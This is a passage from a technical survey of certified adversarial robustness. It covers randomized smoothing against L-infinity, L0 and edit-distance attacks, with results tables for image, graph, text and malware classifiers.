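Among noise vectors of equal L2 length, the first factor favours those that spread their length evenly over all values. These point towards the corners of the cube, where the strongest L-infinity attacks lie, so the shifted and unshifted distributions overlap more. The worst attack provably moves every value by the full r, so the certificate needs only the search over β and an integral, which is estimated by sampling. The sampling error of that integral must be subtracted from the guarantee, in addition to the usual error in p_A.

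On CIFAR-10, the mixed-norm noise certified 60% of images at 2/255, compared with 58% for Gaussian noise. The figures were 47% and 42% at 4/255, and 32% and 25% at 8/255. Some of this gain may come from tuning, because k gives the defender a second way to adjust the noise strength without retraining the network. A variant with the L-infinity norm in both factors did worse than spherical noise in a small test, and a proof in the same paper shows that it is unsuitable for L-infinity. On ImageNet, neither the Gaussian nor the mixed-norm noise gave a non-trivial L-infinity result. Yang and colleagues also found that spherical noise beat both cube-shaped and cross-polytope-shaped noise against L-infinity on CIFAR-10.

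*Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (Shu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) replaces the power 2 in the Gaussian density exp(−‖z‖₂²/…) with other numbers between 1 and 8. Certified accuracy at each L2 radius stayed within one percentage point across these exponents. A second family of distributions also multiplies the density by a power of ‖z‖₂ that pulls the noise towards zero, and in theory it offers a way past the limit set by dimension.

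The theory relies on double sampling, which Linyi Li and colleagues introduced in 2022. The defender measures the vote share of A under the smoothing distribution and under a second distribution, here the same noise cut off beyond a certain length. The worst-case classifier must match both measurements, which narrows the possibilities. Suppose the base classifier always returns the correct class when the noise is shorter than some cut-off, and a fixed share of Gaussian noise is that short. Then the L2 radius is at least 0.02σ√d if d is large. Dividing by √d gives an L-infinity radius of at least 0.02σ, however large the input. With σ = 0.5 this is about 2.5/255.

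Real networks meet this assumption only partly, and the gain did not appear in the experiments, which measured only L2 radii. At L2 radius 1.0 on ImageNet, the best member of the second family certified 36.8% of images and Gaussian noise certified 38.0%, both with double sampling. At radius 3.0, they certified 10.1% and 11.4%. In theory, small exponents also work better, but real networks did best with the largest one. Shu and colleagues conclude that the second family is unlikely to outperform the Gaussian.

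### Comparison with deterministic certification

The barrier applies to certificates from votes, not to L-infinity robustness in general. If the inputs are lists of zeros and ones, any two different inputs are at L-infinity distance 1, so a nearest-neighbour classifier can have a certified radius of 1/2 on all of them, whatever the dimension. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to motivate SortNet, a network in which no layer can increase the L-infinity distance between two inputs. The certified radius is half the gap between the two highest output scores, so computing it takes only one run of the network. Under the same constraint, the certified radius of standard layers cannot exceed 1/(2d) on some data sets as simple as a logical AND. SortNet avoids this limit by sorting the values inside each neuron.

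Other deterministic methods work on ordinary networks. Interval bound propagation works layer by layer, bounding the values each neuron can take when every input value may change by up to ε. It certifies the input if the correct class has the highest score throughout the final ranges. When the ranges are too wide to certify the input, a slower verifier splits the problem into cases. The verifier's worst-case running time is exponential in the size of the network, so researchers train networks to be easy to verify.

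De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trains a network called CC-Dist on a blend of attacked inputs and interval bounds, and also makes it imitate the internal features of a network trained only on attacked inputs. Training only on attacked inputs was not enough for certification. At 8/255, the imitated network kept 41.6% accuracy under a strong standard attack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first 500 test images. With CC-Dist, it certified 35.8% of them.

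Researchers usually compare methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a later method in the same line, also does. The table gives certified accuracy in percent:

| Method | Guarantee | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, converted from L2 (2020) | probabilistic | 58 | 25 |
| Mixed-norm noise (2020) | probabilistic | 60 | 32 |
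| SortNet (2022) | deterministic | 57 | 40 |
| CC-Dist (2026) | deterministic | 64 | 35 |

At 2/255 the two smoothing results fall between the deterministic ones. At 8/255 both deterministic methods do better, and De Palma describes it as well known that Lipschitz networks are superior at that radius. The smoothing figures are old, partly because few people have worked on this norm. In 2025, Hong and colleagues found only two earlier L-infinity results to compare with.

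However, better L2 certificates convert directly to better L-infinity certificates. A smoothed classifier would overtake CC-Dist at 2/255 with more than 64% certified accuracy at L2 radius 0.43, and SortNet at 8/255 with more than 40% at L2 radius 1.74. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% at L2 radius 0.75 and 12.5% at 2.0, and these radii convert to 3.5/255 and 9.2/255. This roughly matches the 2020 Gaussian result at the smaller radius and is below it at the larger one. The paper also lists 8.5% at L2 radius 2.0 with σ = 0.25, a radius of 8σ. No feasible number of votes supports that, so either the guarantee uses more than the vote or the paper measures σ on another scale.

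On ImageNet the order reverses, and smoothing certifies more images. CC-Dist certified 14% of images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels at 1/255. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Gaussian noise certified 29% of full-size images at L2 radius 1.5, which converts to an L-infinity radius of 0.99/255, and the 2026 hybrid network reached 32.7%. Converting from L2 to L-infinity divides the smoothing radius by 388, but smoothing can use a large network, while CC-Dist used one with seven layers. The comparison is only approximate because the images differ in size.

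### Routes around the barrier

The theorem assumes that the certificate uses only p_A, so one way to avoid its limit is to measure more about the base classifier. Yang and colleagues point to a "full-information" version of the divergence method by Dvijotham and colleagues, which uses many statistics of the classifier's outputs and takes about 100 times as long. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a certified radius that also uses Lipschitz continuity. But the L2 radius still has to be divided by √d to give an L-infinity radius, so extra information removes the dependence on dimension only if it makes the L2 radius grow in proportion to √d, as the double-sampling assumption does.

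Yang and colleagues proved the barrier for two classes and left open whether it holds for schemes that exploit having many classes. Current certificates compare only the two leading classes, so the barrier applies to them.

Restricting the attacker has the most immediate effect, because the d in √d then counts only the values that the attacker can change. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) certifies language models that read a description of a network connection and decide whether it is an attack. A remote attacker can directly set between 14 and 27 of the listed features, such as packet sizes and flags, and the method adds Gaussian noise only to those. Covering an L-infinity budget of 0.05 on features scaled to unit range then requires an L2 radius of only 0.19 to 0.26. The method certified 55 to 100% of the connections in two data sets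 at that budget.

The median certified radius at the lowest noise level, σ = 0.25, was about 0.45. This is the most that 200 unanimous votes can give, and Li could not feasibly run more than 200 copies through a language model. It is too small for the larger budgets in the same threat model, 0.15 and 0.30, which need L2 radii of at least 0.56 and 1.12.

Training on the right noise mattered more than the choice of features. When models were trained on the restricted noise, noise on all features did up to 72 points worse. The gap shrank to between 4 and 19 points on one data set when the model for noise on all features was trained on that same noise. On a third data set, the method certified at most 24% until Li trained with more noisy copies, which raised this to 76% for one model and 69% for another.

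This kind of certificate depends on a correct list of features. Li leaves out features that an attacker can influence only indirectly, such as average flow rates, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who changes them by altering traffic over a longer period.

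## Certifying against changes to a few pixels by random ablation

An L0 attacker can change only a few input values but can set them to anything. Because the size of each change does not matter, this threat model also suits tabular data, where features such as temperature and house price have no common unit.

Additive noise works poorly against changes to a few pixels, because every pixel needs enough noise to mask a jump from black to white. Changing r whole pixels of a colour image can produce an L2 change of √(3r), which is 1.73 for one pixel and 3.87 for five. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used this formula to convert Gaussian certificates, with standard deviations up to 1. The converted certificates covered 23% of ImageNet images for one changed pixel and none for five. No network could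 have been certified against five, because 100,000 noisy copies can certify an L2 radius of at most 3.8σ, which is less than 3.87 even at σ = 1.

### Replacing values at random

Lee and colleagues used discrete noise instead. Each input value keeps its true level with probability a. Otherwise it switches to one of the other possible levels, each of which has probability b. Suppose the attacker changes a single value. The noisy copies then differ only in what they show at that position:

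| Level shown at the changed position | Probability before the attack | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| The clean level | a | b |
| The attacker's level | b | a |
| Any other level | 1 − a − b | 1 − a − b |

The worst base classifier returns another class whenever the copy shows the attacker's level. The share of such copies rises from b to a, so if the losing share is at least b, the prediction holds for

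p_A > 1/2 + a − b

The certificate does not depend on how much a pixel's value changes. For an image with 256 levels and a = 0.1, b is 0.0035, and class A needs 59.6% of the votes.

When the attacker changes several values, the outcomes can be grouped by how many values differ from the clean input and how many differ from the attacked one. The usual worst-case argument then gives a tight certificate. There can be up to (d + 1)² groups, and many of their probabilities are too small for ordinary floating-point numbers, so the calculation uses exact integers. For ImageNet, it took about four days for each pair of a and radius, but the result can be reused for every network. For MNIST's 28 by 28 images of handwritten digits, it took less than a second.

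On MNIST images rounded to black and white, the method certified 92% of the test images against one changed pixel, 77% against two and 52% against four. Lee and colleagues also tried every possible change to one or two pixels and found that the true figures were 95% for one and 93% for two. The certificate was nearly exact for one pixel but missed about 15% of the test images for two, because it must also hold for base classifiers far worse than the real one.

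On ImageNet, it certified 54% of images against one changed colour value and 39% against two, compared with 37% and 29% for Gaussian noise. An attacker who controls a whole pixel can change three colour values, and the certified share against three changes was 34%.

### Hiding values instead

Random replacement gives the base classifier no indication of which values are real. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) instead keeps k of the d pixels, chosen uniformly at random, and replaces the others with a "no information" symbol, so the classifier can tell which pixels are real. The base classifier labels many such copies, and the method returns the most common label.

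The proof compares the clean image x and the attacked image x′ under the same choice of kept pixels. If none of the r changed pixels is among the kept ones, the two ablated images are identical, and the base classifier must give them the same label. Only the other choices can change a vote. There are C(d, k) ways to keep k pixels out of d, and C(d − r, k) of them avoid all the changed pixels, so the vote share of any class changes by at most

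Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k)

Class A keeps its majority if p_A − Δ > 1/2. If the defender also has an upper bound on the runner-up's share p_B, then p_A − p_B > 2Δ is enough for A to remain the top class.

An MNIST image has d = 784 pixels. Suppose the defender keeps k = 45 of them and the attacker changes r = 8. The chance that the first changed pixel is hidden is 739/784, the chance that the second is also hidden is then 738/783, and so on. The chance that all eight are hidden is the product of these fractions, 0.62, so Δ is 0.38 and p_A must exceed 0.88. With nine changed pixels, p_A must exceed 0.91. With 12, Δ is more than one half, so even a unanimous vote certifies at most 11 changed pixels.

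When k is a small part of d, the certified radius is roughly

r ≈ (d/k) · ln( 1 / (1.5 − p_A) )

The certified radius r can never be much more than 0.69·d/k pixels, where d is the number of pixels in the image and k is the number left visible. The same certificate covers any patch with at most r pixels, though methods built for patches also use the fact that the changed pixels must be contiguous. The idea extends to text by hiding words instead of pixels.

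Ablation and random replacement need almost the same vote share to certify the same radius, but ablation gives the network more information about the original image. Levine and Feizi compared the two on ImageNet-sized inputs, counting colour values separately, for a radius of one value and a vote share of 59.6%. Random replacement preserves 10% of the values on average, and ablation can keep 9.6%. If all colour levels were equally likely, an ablated copy would carry about 116,000 bits of information about the original, compared with 51,000 bits with random replacement.

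### How to represent a hidden pixel

The symbol for a hidden pixel must differ from every real colour. If it were black, the network could not tell a hidden pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi store each grey level s as the pair (s, 1 − s), so black is (0, 1) and white is (1, 0). A hidden pixel is (0, 0), which no grey level can produce. Colour images therefore need six channels instead of three.

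A simpler choice is to fill hidden pixels with the average colour of the training set. This lowered accuracy by half a point on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The median radius fell from 8 to 7 on MNIST and stayed at 7 on CIFAR-10. Average grey is rare enough in real images that the network can usually distinguish hidden pixels from real ones. The fill colour affects accuracy but not the validity of the certificate, because the proof only needs two ablated copies to be identical whenever their kept pixels are.

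### Choosing how many pixels to keep

Keeping more pixels makes the images easier to classify, but also makes the kept set more likely to contain a changed pixel. The table shows this trade-off in Levine and Feizi's experiments. The median radius is the largest number of changed pixels against which at least half of all test images keep a certified correct label. The last column gives the radius, calculated from the formula for Δ, when all 10,000 copies they used for an image get the same label.

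| Data set | Pixels kept | Accuracy | Median radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (784 pixels) | 25 | 93% | 5 | 21 |
| | 45 | 97% | 8 | 11 |
| | 100 | 99% | 4 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 (1,024 pixels) | 25 | 68% | 6 | 27 |
| | 75 | 78% | 7 | 9 |
| | 150 | 85% | 4 | 4 |
| ImageNet (50,176 pixels) | 500 | 53% | 0 | 69 |
| | 1,000 | 61% | 16 | 34 |
| | 2,000 | 63% | 11 | 17 |

In these results, a pixel is one grey value on MNIST and a colour triple on the other two data sets. When the number of kept pixels, k, is small, the network's errors limit the certified radius. When k is large, the formula limits it. On CIFAR-10 at k = 150, for example, the median radius is already the largest the formula allows at that k. The best k is therefore somewhere in between.

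The ImageNet medians are low partly because the network misclassifies many images. Among the 61% of images that the k = 1,000 model certified for the correct class, the median radius was 33, one pixel below the maximum. The votes on those images must have been nearly unanimous, so a smaller k would give them larger radii but would misclassify more of the other images.

Levine and Feizi trained the base classifier on ablated images with the same k. On CIFAR-10 it memorized the training set. At k = 75 it labelled 99% of ablated training images correctly but only 74% of ablated test images, even though the same ablation probably never appeared twice in training. A larger network overfitted slightly less. They also attacked the MNIST model with a black-box search for small sets of pixels. The median successful attack changed 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an unprotected network and 22 for the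 best earlier defence. The true robustness of the median image therefore lies between 8 and 31 pixels.

Lee and colleagues' random replacement method has a median radius of 4 on MNIST, compared with 8 for ablation. On ImageNet the medians are 1 and 16, but the first counts single colour values and the second counts whole pixels, so the actual gap is wider. Jia and colleagues compared the two methods on the same scale. On ImageNet, ablation certified 60% of images against one changed pixel and 59% against five, while random replacement certified 34% and 7%.

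### Tighter bounds from the same votes

Jia and colleagues proved that the ablation radius for the winning class can't be improved without knowing more about the base classifier. The worst classifier returns A on every clean copy whose kept set includes a changed pixel, and another class on every corresponding attacked copy. Levine and Feizi's version is loose only because it doesn't use the fact that a true vote share must be a whole multiple of 1/C(d, k), which allows the estimate of p_A to be rounded up. With d = 784 and k = 45 there are more than 10⁷³ kept sets, so the rounding has no practical effect. Jia and colleagues report negligible differences between the two formulas.

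The practical gain came from estimating the runner-up's share instead of setting it to 1 − p_A. The estimate uses Clopper–Pearson bounds for all the classes at once, dividing the allowed error among them. On ImageNet with 1,000 kept pixels, this raised certified accuracy against one changed pixel from 60% to 63%.

The gain is larger when the defender keeps very few pixels, because the losing votes then spread over many classes. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, tuned k for each certificate. On CIFAR-10 the median radius was 7 with the original rule and 10 with Jia and colleagues' version, which kept 15 pixels. Changing ten pixels affects 14% of the possible 15-pixel sets, so A must have 64% of the votes under the original rule but only a 28-point lead over the runner-up under Jia and colleagues' rule. On MNIST the median rose from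 8 to 10.

Jia and colleagues also certify that a class stays among the top few, which matters for search results and recommendations. Suppose the vote shares on an ImageNet image are 40%, 25%, 20% and 10%, with the rest spread thinly. The leader stays first as long as 2Δ is below 15 points, which with 1,000 kept pixels covers 3 changed pixels. To push it out of the top three, the attacker must lift three other classes above it, and at least two of them start with no more than 20% and 10%. Those two have at most 30 points between them and can gain at most Δ in total, but each must reach 40 − Δ. They can't do this while Δ is below 16.7 points, so the top-three guarantee covers 9 changed pixels. The certified radius for such guarantees may be one pixel smaller than the best possible. On ImageNet, 69% of images kept the true label in the top three against any 5 changed pixels.

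### Exact votes over fixed parts

There are far too many possible random kept sets to evaluate them all. A defender can instead get an exact vote by splitting the pixels into T fixed, disjoint parts and running the base classifier on each part alone. Each pixel belongs to only one part, so changing r pixels can alter at most r votes. Moving a vote from A to the runner-up shrinks A's lead by two, so A still wins if r is less than half its lead. With 115 parts, A still wins a vote of 60 to 35 after any 12 pixel changes, which at worst make it 48 to 47.

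*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models* (Levine and Feizi, 2022) derives this scheme as the p = 0 case of its noise for fractional sizes. One network classifies all the parts, and the results are combined by vote. On ImageNet, the most computationally demanding setting used 100 copies and took 0.13 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 16 seconds on four cards for random ablation. Its certified accuracies were somewhat lower than those of random ablation, particularly on ImageNet. The scheme can count changes by whole pixel, keeping or hiding a pixel's three colour values together, or by single colour value.

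Part of the loss arises because an attacker can put every changed pixel in a different part, whereas some random kept sets contain more than one. In the MNIST example above, 8 changed pixels touch 38% of random kept sets of 45 pixels. If the parts had 45 pixels each, the same number of changes could alter 46% of the votes. The difference is much smaller with many small parts. For 115 parts and 13 changes, the share is 11.3% with parts and 10.7% with random sets.

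Hammoudeh and Lowd train a separate small network on each part, a method called feature partition aggregation. They also replace the plain vote with a run-off. In the second round, every network votes for whichever of the two leading classes it scores higher, so networks that first voted for other classes still affect the result. An attacker must either reverse the run-off or push the winner out of the top two, and the certificate is based on whichever needs fewer changes.

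| Method | What counts as one change on colour images | Median radius, MNIST | Median radius, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement (Lee and colleagues) | One colour value | 4 | not tested |
| Ablation, original rule | A whole pixel | 8 | 7 |
| Ablation, Jia and colleagues' rule | A whole pixel | 10 | 10 |
| Feature partition, plain vote | A whole pixel | 9 | 11 |
| Feature partition, run-off | A whole pixel | 12 | 13 |

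Most of the partition method's advantage over ablation comes from the run-off. With a plain vote, the partition method is one pixel ahead on CIFAR-10 and one behind on MNIST. Giving each network a regular grid of pixels spread over the whole image, instead of a random part, raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 16 points. At its best median radius, the method labelled 62% of CIFAR-10 images and 87% of MNIST images correctly. At a median radius of 10, the level that ablation reached, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75%, compared with 65% for ablation.

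Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 7 milliseconds, about 740 times faster than with 100,000 ablated copies, but training the 115 networks took about 10 times as long as training one ablation model. The guarantee also holds if an attacker controls a few pixel positions in every training image as well as in the test image, because only the networks that use those positions can be affected. Hammoudeh and Lowd are concerned with data assembled from many sources, such as a network of sensors, where one compromised sensor corrupts a column of every record. On two such tables, of weather and house prices, their median radii were 4 and 3 columns, compared with 1 for ablation on both. Part of that gain comes from being able to use decision trees, which do well on tables. Ablation requires a model that can learn from inputs with missing values, and their ablation baseline was linear.

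### Classifying with boxes

Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, replace the vote with Box-NN, a classifier that represents each class with boxes. Each box gives an allowed range for every pixel. The L0 distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their range, so changing one pixel changes the distance by at most one. If the nearest box of class A is 3 pixels away and the nearest box of any other class is 20 away, an attacker needs at least 9 changes to make the other class closer. The calculation is deterministic and takes one pass over the boxes. Pal and colleagues report better certificates than earlier methods over a wide range of radii on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of small clothing images. Both datasets have centred objects on plain backgrounds, so a range per pixel describes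 a class fairly well. Photographs are a much harder test because the object can be anywhere in the image.

A theorem motivates the boxes. If some classifier withstands changes to r of n pixels, then nearly all images of at least one class lie in a region whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−r²/n). The theorem constrains the data only weakly at the radii in the table above, because for r = 13 and n = 784 the exponential is still 0.81. The constraint is strong only when people, or some other robust classifier, can tolerate changes to many pixels.

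### Sparse data and graphs

Many inputs are long lists of zeros with a few ones, such as the words that occur in a document or the links in a network. Random replacement then means flipping bits, and flipping all bits at the same rate destroys the data. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) gives the example of a citation network with 2,810 papers. Flipping 1% of all possible links would add about 28 random links per paper, while the average paper has only 6 real ones.

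Their remedy is to flip ones and zeros at different rates. For example, a one becomes a zero with probability 0.6 and a zero becomes a one with probability 0.01. The certificate then has separate radii for the ones that the attacker deletes and the ones that the attacker adds. Both follow from the usual worst-case argument:

- If the attacker deletes a one, the chance that a noisy copy shows a zero there rises from 0.6 to 0.99, a factor of 1.65. A losing share below 0.5/1.65 stays below one half, so p_A must exceed 0.70.
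- If the attacker adds a one, the chance that a noisy copy shows a one there rises from 0.01 to 0.40, and the chance that it shows a zero falls from 0.99 to 0.60. In the worst case the losing share includes every copy that shows a one, and the rest of it shrinks by a factor of 1.65. It then reaches one half if it started at 0.175, so p_A must exceed 0.825.

The noise here depends on the input, a property that invalidated several of the earlier methods. This certificate is still valid because the flipping rule is fixed and the certificate accounts for the rule's effect on both the clean and the attacked input.

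Bojchevski and colleagues tested the noise on a graph neural network, which classifies each paper from its own words and its links to others. Each change adds or deletes one word in the list attached to a paper. The table gives the average certified radius when the attacker makes only one kind of change:

| Noise | Deleted words | Added words |
|---|---|---|
| Flip every bit with probability 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
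| Ablation, keeping 20% of the entries | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Flip ones with 0.6 and zeros with 0.01 | 10.0 | 3.4 |
| Flip ones with 0.8 and zeros with 0.01 | 12.7 | 4.9 |

Certificates against added links were the hardest to get. Most papers have few links, so adding several to papers in another field can change a prediction. Certifying against added links requires the deletion radius, because the certificate has to reach from the altered graph back to the clean one. This radius is much larger if the noise only deletes links, which also avoids adding many false links to the graph.

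The same paper avoids the long computation in Lee and colleagues' certificate. The noise has the same distribution at positions where the clean and attacked inputs agree, so those positions cancel out of the likelihood ratio. The remaining r changed positions give 2r + 1 groups, or r + 1 for binary data, whatever the size of the input.

### Flipping concepts instead of pixels

Bit-flip noise can also act on a model's internal description of an image. A concept bottleneck model first predicts readable attributes, such as "red wings" or "long beak", and derives the class from them. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares such models with ordinary classifiers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used an image generator with a layer of 15 to 18 yes-or-no concepts, flipped each concept at random, generated the image and took a vote over the labels. Lee and colleagues' certificate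 then gives how many concepts an attacker can flip without changing the winning label.

At a flip probability of 0.1, flipping one concept raises the probability of the attacker's value from 0.1 to 0.9. The total probability of the other classes can therefore grow ninefold, so p_A must exceed 94.4% to certify against one flipped concept and 99.4% to certify against two. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for concept models, which had larger certified radii than ordinary classifiers in one task and smaller ones in another from the same data set. The radius is measured in concepts in the generator, and the certificate does not limit how many concepts a change to a single pixel of a photograph might flip.

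## Certifying text and other sequences against edits

Ablation and bit flips assume that every input has the same fixed positions, but text and program files don't. If an attacker inserts "Please" at the start of an email, every later word shifts by one position, so a position-by-position comparison counts almost the whole message as changed. Additive noise fails too, because words and byte codes have no numeric scale.

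The usual measure for such inputs is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Measured in words, "Claim your free prize now" is two edits away from "Claim your prize right now". The defender chooses the unit, such as a word, a character, a byte or a machine instruction.

### Masking words against substitutions

If the attacker can only replace words, the text's length stays fixed and random ablation still applies. In RanMASK, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, hide a random share of the words and take a vote over many masked copies. They replace each hidden word with the mask symbol that language models such as BERT learn to fill in during training, so the base classifier can already handle missing words. Earlier certificates against synonym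 substitution required knowing the attacker's synonym table, but RanMASK's certificate covers any replacement, including misspellings such as "fo0tba1l".

The ablation bound also applies to text, with words in place of pixels. A news item in AG News, a benchmark for sorting news by topic, has about 38 words, so masking 90% of them leaves 4 visible. Changing five words affects 45% of the possible choices of visible words, so the top class needs 95% of the votes to certify the prediction. Changing six affects 51%, so no share of the votes is enough.

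Zeng and colleagues report a median certified radius of five words on AG News, with 91% accuracy. On SST2, a set of short film-review sentences, the best median was two words, and accuracy fell from 92% to 83%. With 90% of words masked, the SST2 classifier did no better than guessing, because one or two words often express the sentiment and the mask usually hid them.

The radii from Zeng and colleagues may be slightly too large. Their proof multiplies the share of affected copies by β, the fraction of those copies that vote for the winning class. β depends on which words the attacker changes, but they estimate it by averaging over random choices and then set it to roughly p_A. An attacker can choose words with a higher β. For example, suppose each copy of a ten-word sentence has four words visible, and the classifier returns A on every copy that shows one key word and on three quarters of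 the others. A gets 85% of the votes, and the published rule certifies one change because 0.85 − 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.51, which is above one half. But replacing the key word can cut A's share to 45%. Setting β to 1, as in the ordinary ablation bound, avoids the problem.

*RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank documents. None of these certificates covers insertions, because masking preserves length. A masked copy of a 39-word text never equals a masked copy of a 38-word text, so the two sets of copies do not overlap.

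### Deleting words covers all three edits

Deletion restores the overlap because texts of different lengths can become identical after deletions. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) deletes each item independently with probability p_del, joins the remaining items and classifies the result. Although the noise only deletes items, the certificate also covers insertions and substitutions.

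The proof compares the text x with an altered text x′. Let z be the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. Suppose x has m words outside z, and x′ has m′.

1. With probability p_del^m, all m extra words disappear from x, and what remains is a random copy of z. Let s be the share of such copies on which the base classifier returns A.
2. All other copies of x together have probability 1 − p_del^m. Even if A wins every one of them, p_A is at most p_del^m · s + 1 − p_del^m. Therefore p_del^m · s is at least p_A − 1 + p_del^m.
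3. With probability p_del^m′, all the extra words disappear from x′, which also leaves a random copy of z. A's share on x′ is therefore at least p_del^m′ · s.

Combining the steps, A's share on x′ is at least

p_del^(m′ − m) · (p_A − 1 + p_del^m)

A substitution is the most damaging edit, because it puts one word outside z in both texts. With r substitutions, m and m′ both equal r and the bound becomes p_A − 1 + p_del^r. This stays above one half for

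r < ln(1.5 − p_A) / ln(p_del)

With a deletion rate of 0.9, each copy of a 200-word email keeps about 20 words. Suppose 95% of the copies are classified as spam. If the altered email has one word replaced and one added, m is 1 and m′ is 2, so the spam share is at least 0.9 × (0.95 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.765. For arbitrary edits, ln(0.55)/ln(0.9) is 5.7, so the certificate covers up to five edits. After five substitutions the spam share is at least 54%, but after six it could be 48%.

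Masking each word independently at the same rate would need exactly the same vote share against substitutions, so the formula's extra coverage does not require a larger share. The certificate is not the best possible, however, because many deletion patterns leave the same sequence, which makes the exact likelihood ratio too hard to compute.

The radius grows if the attacker can make only one kind of edit. The certificate runs from the received text back to the clean one, so the attacker's insertions enter the bound as deletions. For the email above:

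| What the attacker can do | Condition on r | Edits covered |
|---|---|---|
| Any edits | r < ln(1.5 − p_A) / ln(p_del) | 5 |
| Only delete | r < ln(1/(2p_A)) / ln(p_del) | 6 |
| Only insert | r < ln(2(1 − p_A)) / ln(p_del) | 21 |

Even a unanimous vote certifies robustness to at most 6 arbitrary edits at a deletion rate of 90%, 13 at 95% and 68 at 99%, regardless of input length.

### Results on malware and text

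Huang and colleagues tested deletion on MalConv, a network that reads the raw bytes of a program and decides whether it is malicious. On one data set, deleting 99.5% of the bytes gave 96.5% accuracy, compared with 98.9% without smoothing. The median certified radius was 137 bytes, one below the maximum, and certified accuracy at 128 bytes was 91%. A radius of 128 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file, but it is large enough to matter because 83% of the matches in a widely used set of hand-written detection rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes. On a second data set, deleting 99% of the bytes cut accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%, with a median radius of 68 bytes.

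In malware detection, the defender can also label a file malicious on much less than half of the votes, because few attackers want a harmless file flagged. This raised the median certified radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes with no loss of accuracy. At that deletion rate, 582 bytes corresponds to a threshold of about 5% of the votes, and harmless files lose most of their certified radius at that threshold.

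*CERT-ED* (Huang et al., 2024) extended the certificate to many classes by using the runner-up's share, and compared deletion with masking on the language model RoBERTa. The table shows accuracy and, in brackets, the median number of certified edits. The deletion and masking rates are equal on each data set and lie between 80% and 95%.

| Data set | Words per text | No smoothing | Masking | Deletion |
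|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 38 | 94.8% | 93.9% (2) | 93.3% (2) |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 93.5% | 86.9% (2) | 88.3% (2) |
| SpamAssassin (spam) | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% (6) | 97.8% (6) |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% (6) | 98.3% (6) |
| SatNews (satire) | 385 | 94.2% | 90.1% (7) | 92.1% (8) |

Deletion and masking have nearly equal certified radii, but the masking radii cover only substitutions. Deletion also ran about three times as fast, because its copies are shorter. Masking does better on short texts, where the positions of the surviving words carry information. Deletion's certificate covers more kinds of edits, but deletion was not always more robust to actual attacks. On AG News, an attack that inserts and replaces words left deletion with 68% accuracy and masking with 77%. This is partly because the attack had a fixed time limit and could query the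 faster deletion classifier about twice as often.

### Matching the deletion rate to the length

A single deletion rate works poorly for texts of varying length. At 90%, a 20-word review shrinks to two words, while a 1,000-word review keeps 100, far more than a classifier usually needs. The long review could tolerate much heavier deletion, but the fixed rate caps its radius at six edits.

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, make the rate depend on the length n:

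rate = max(p_min, 1 − k/n)

Above a certain length, every text keeps about k words on average. For IMDB, the minimum deletion rate p_min is 0.9 and k is 23. A 230-word review then loses 90% of its words on average, and a 460-word review loses 95%, which raises its maximum certified radius to 13 substitutions. The minimum rate keeps short texts from having a radius of zero.

The random operation now depends on the input, the feature that invalidated several Gaussian methods. An attacker who inserts a word changes the length and therefore the deletion rate, so the certificate has to account for two rates. AdaptDel does this by checking every mix of edits:

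1. For a candidate radius r, list every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to r.
2. Each combination fixes the length of the altered text, and the length fixes its deletion rate.
3. Bound the lowest share that A could have at that rate, and the highest share that the runner-up could have.
4. Accept r if A stays ahead for every combination, then try r + 1.

Step 3 adapts the earlier proof. Changing the rate multiplies the probability of a copy that keeps i words of z by a factor that depends only on i. The worst base classifier therefore returns A on the copies whose probability falls by the largest factor after the edit, and sorting by i finds them. These calculations take under 5% of the certification time.

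The approach works here because the rule keeps the average number of surviving words constant. Adding one word to a 460-word review raises the deletion rate from 95% to only 95.01%, and the copies look almost the same as before. By contrast, a varying Gaussian scale fails in high dimension.

The paper reports that its methods raise the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average, but the gain depends heavily on the data and the version. The table gives the mean radius, with accuracy in brackets. The tuned version searches for the best number of surviving words in each length band.

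| Data set | Fixed 90% | Length rule | Tuned by length band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (five star ratings) | 0.75 (59%) | 0.99 (57%) | 0.77 (56%) |
| IMDB | 2.35 (88%) | 2.86 (88%) | 2.77 (88%) |
| SpamAssassin | 5.03 (98%) | 6.25 (98%) | 12.35 (97%) |
| LUN | 4.94 (98%) | 5.65 (98%) | 10.69 (95%) |

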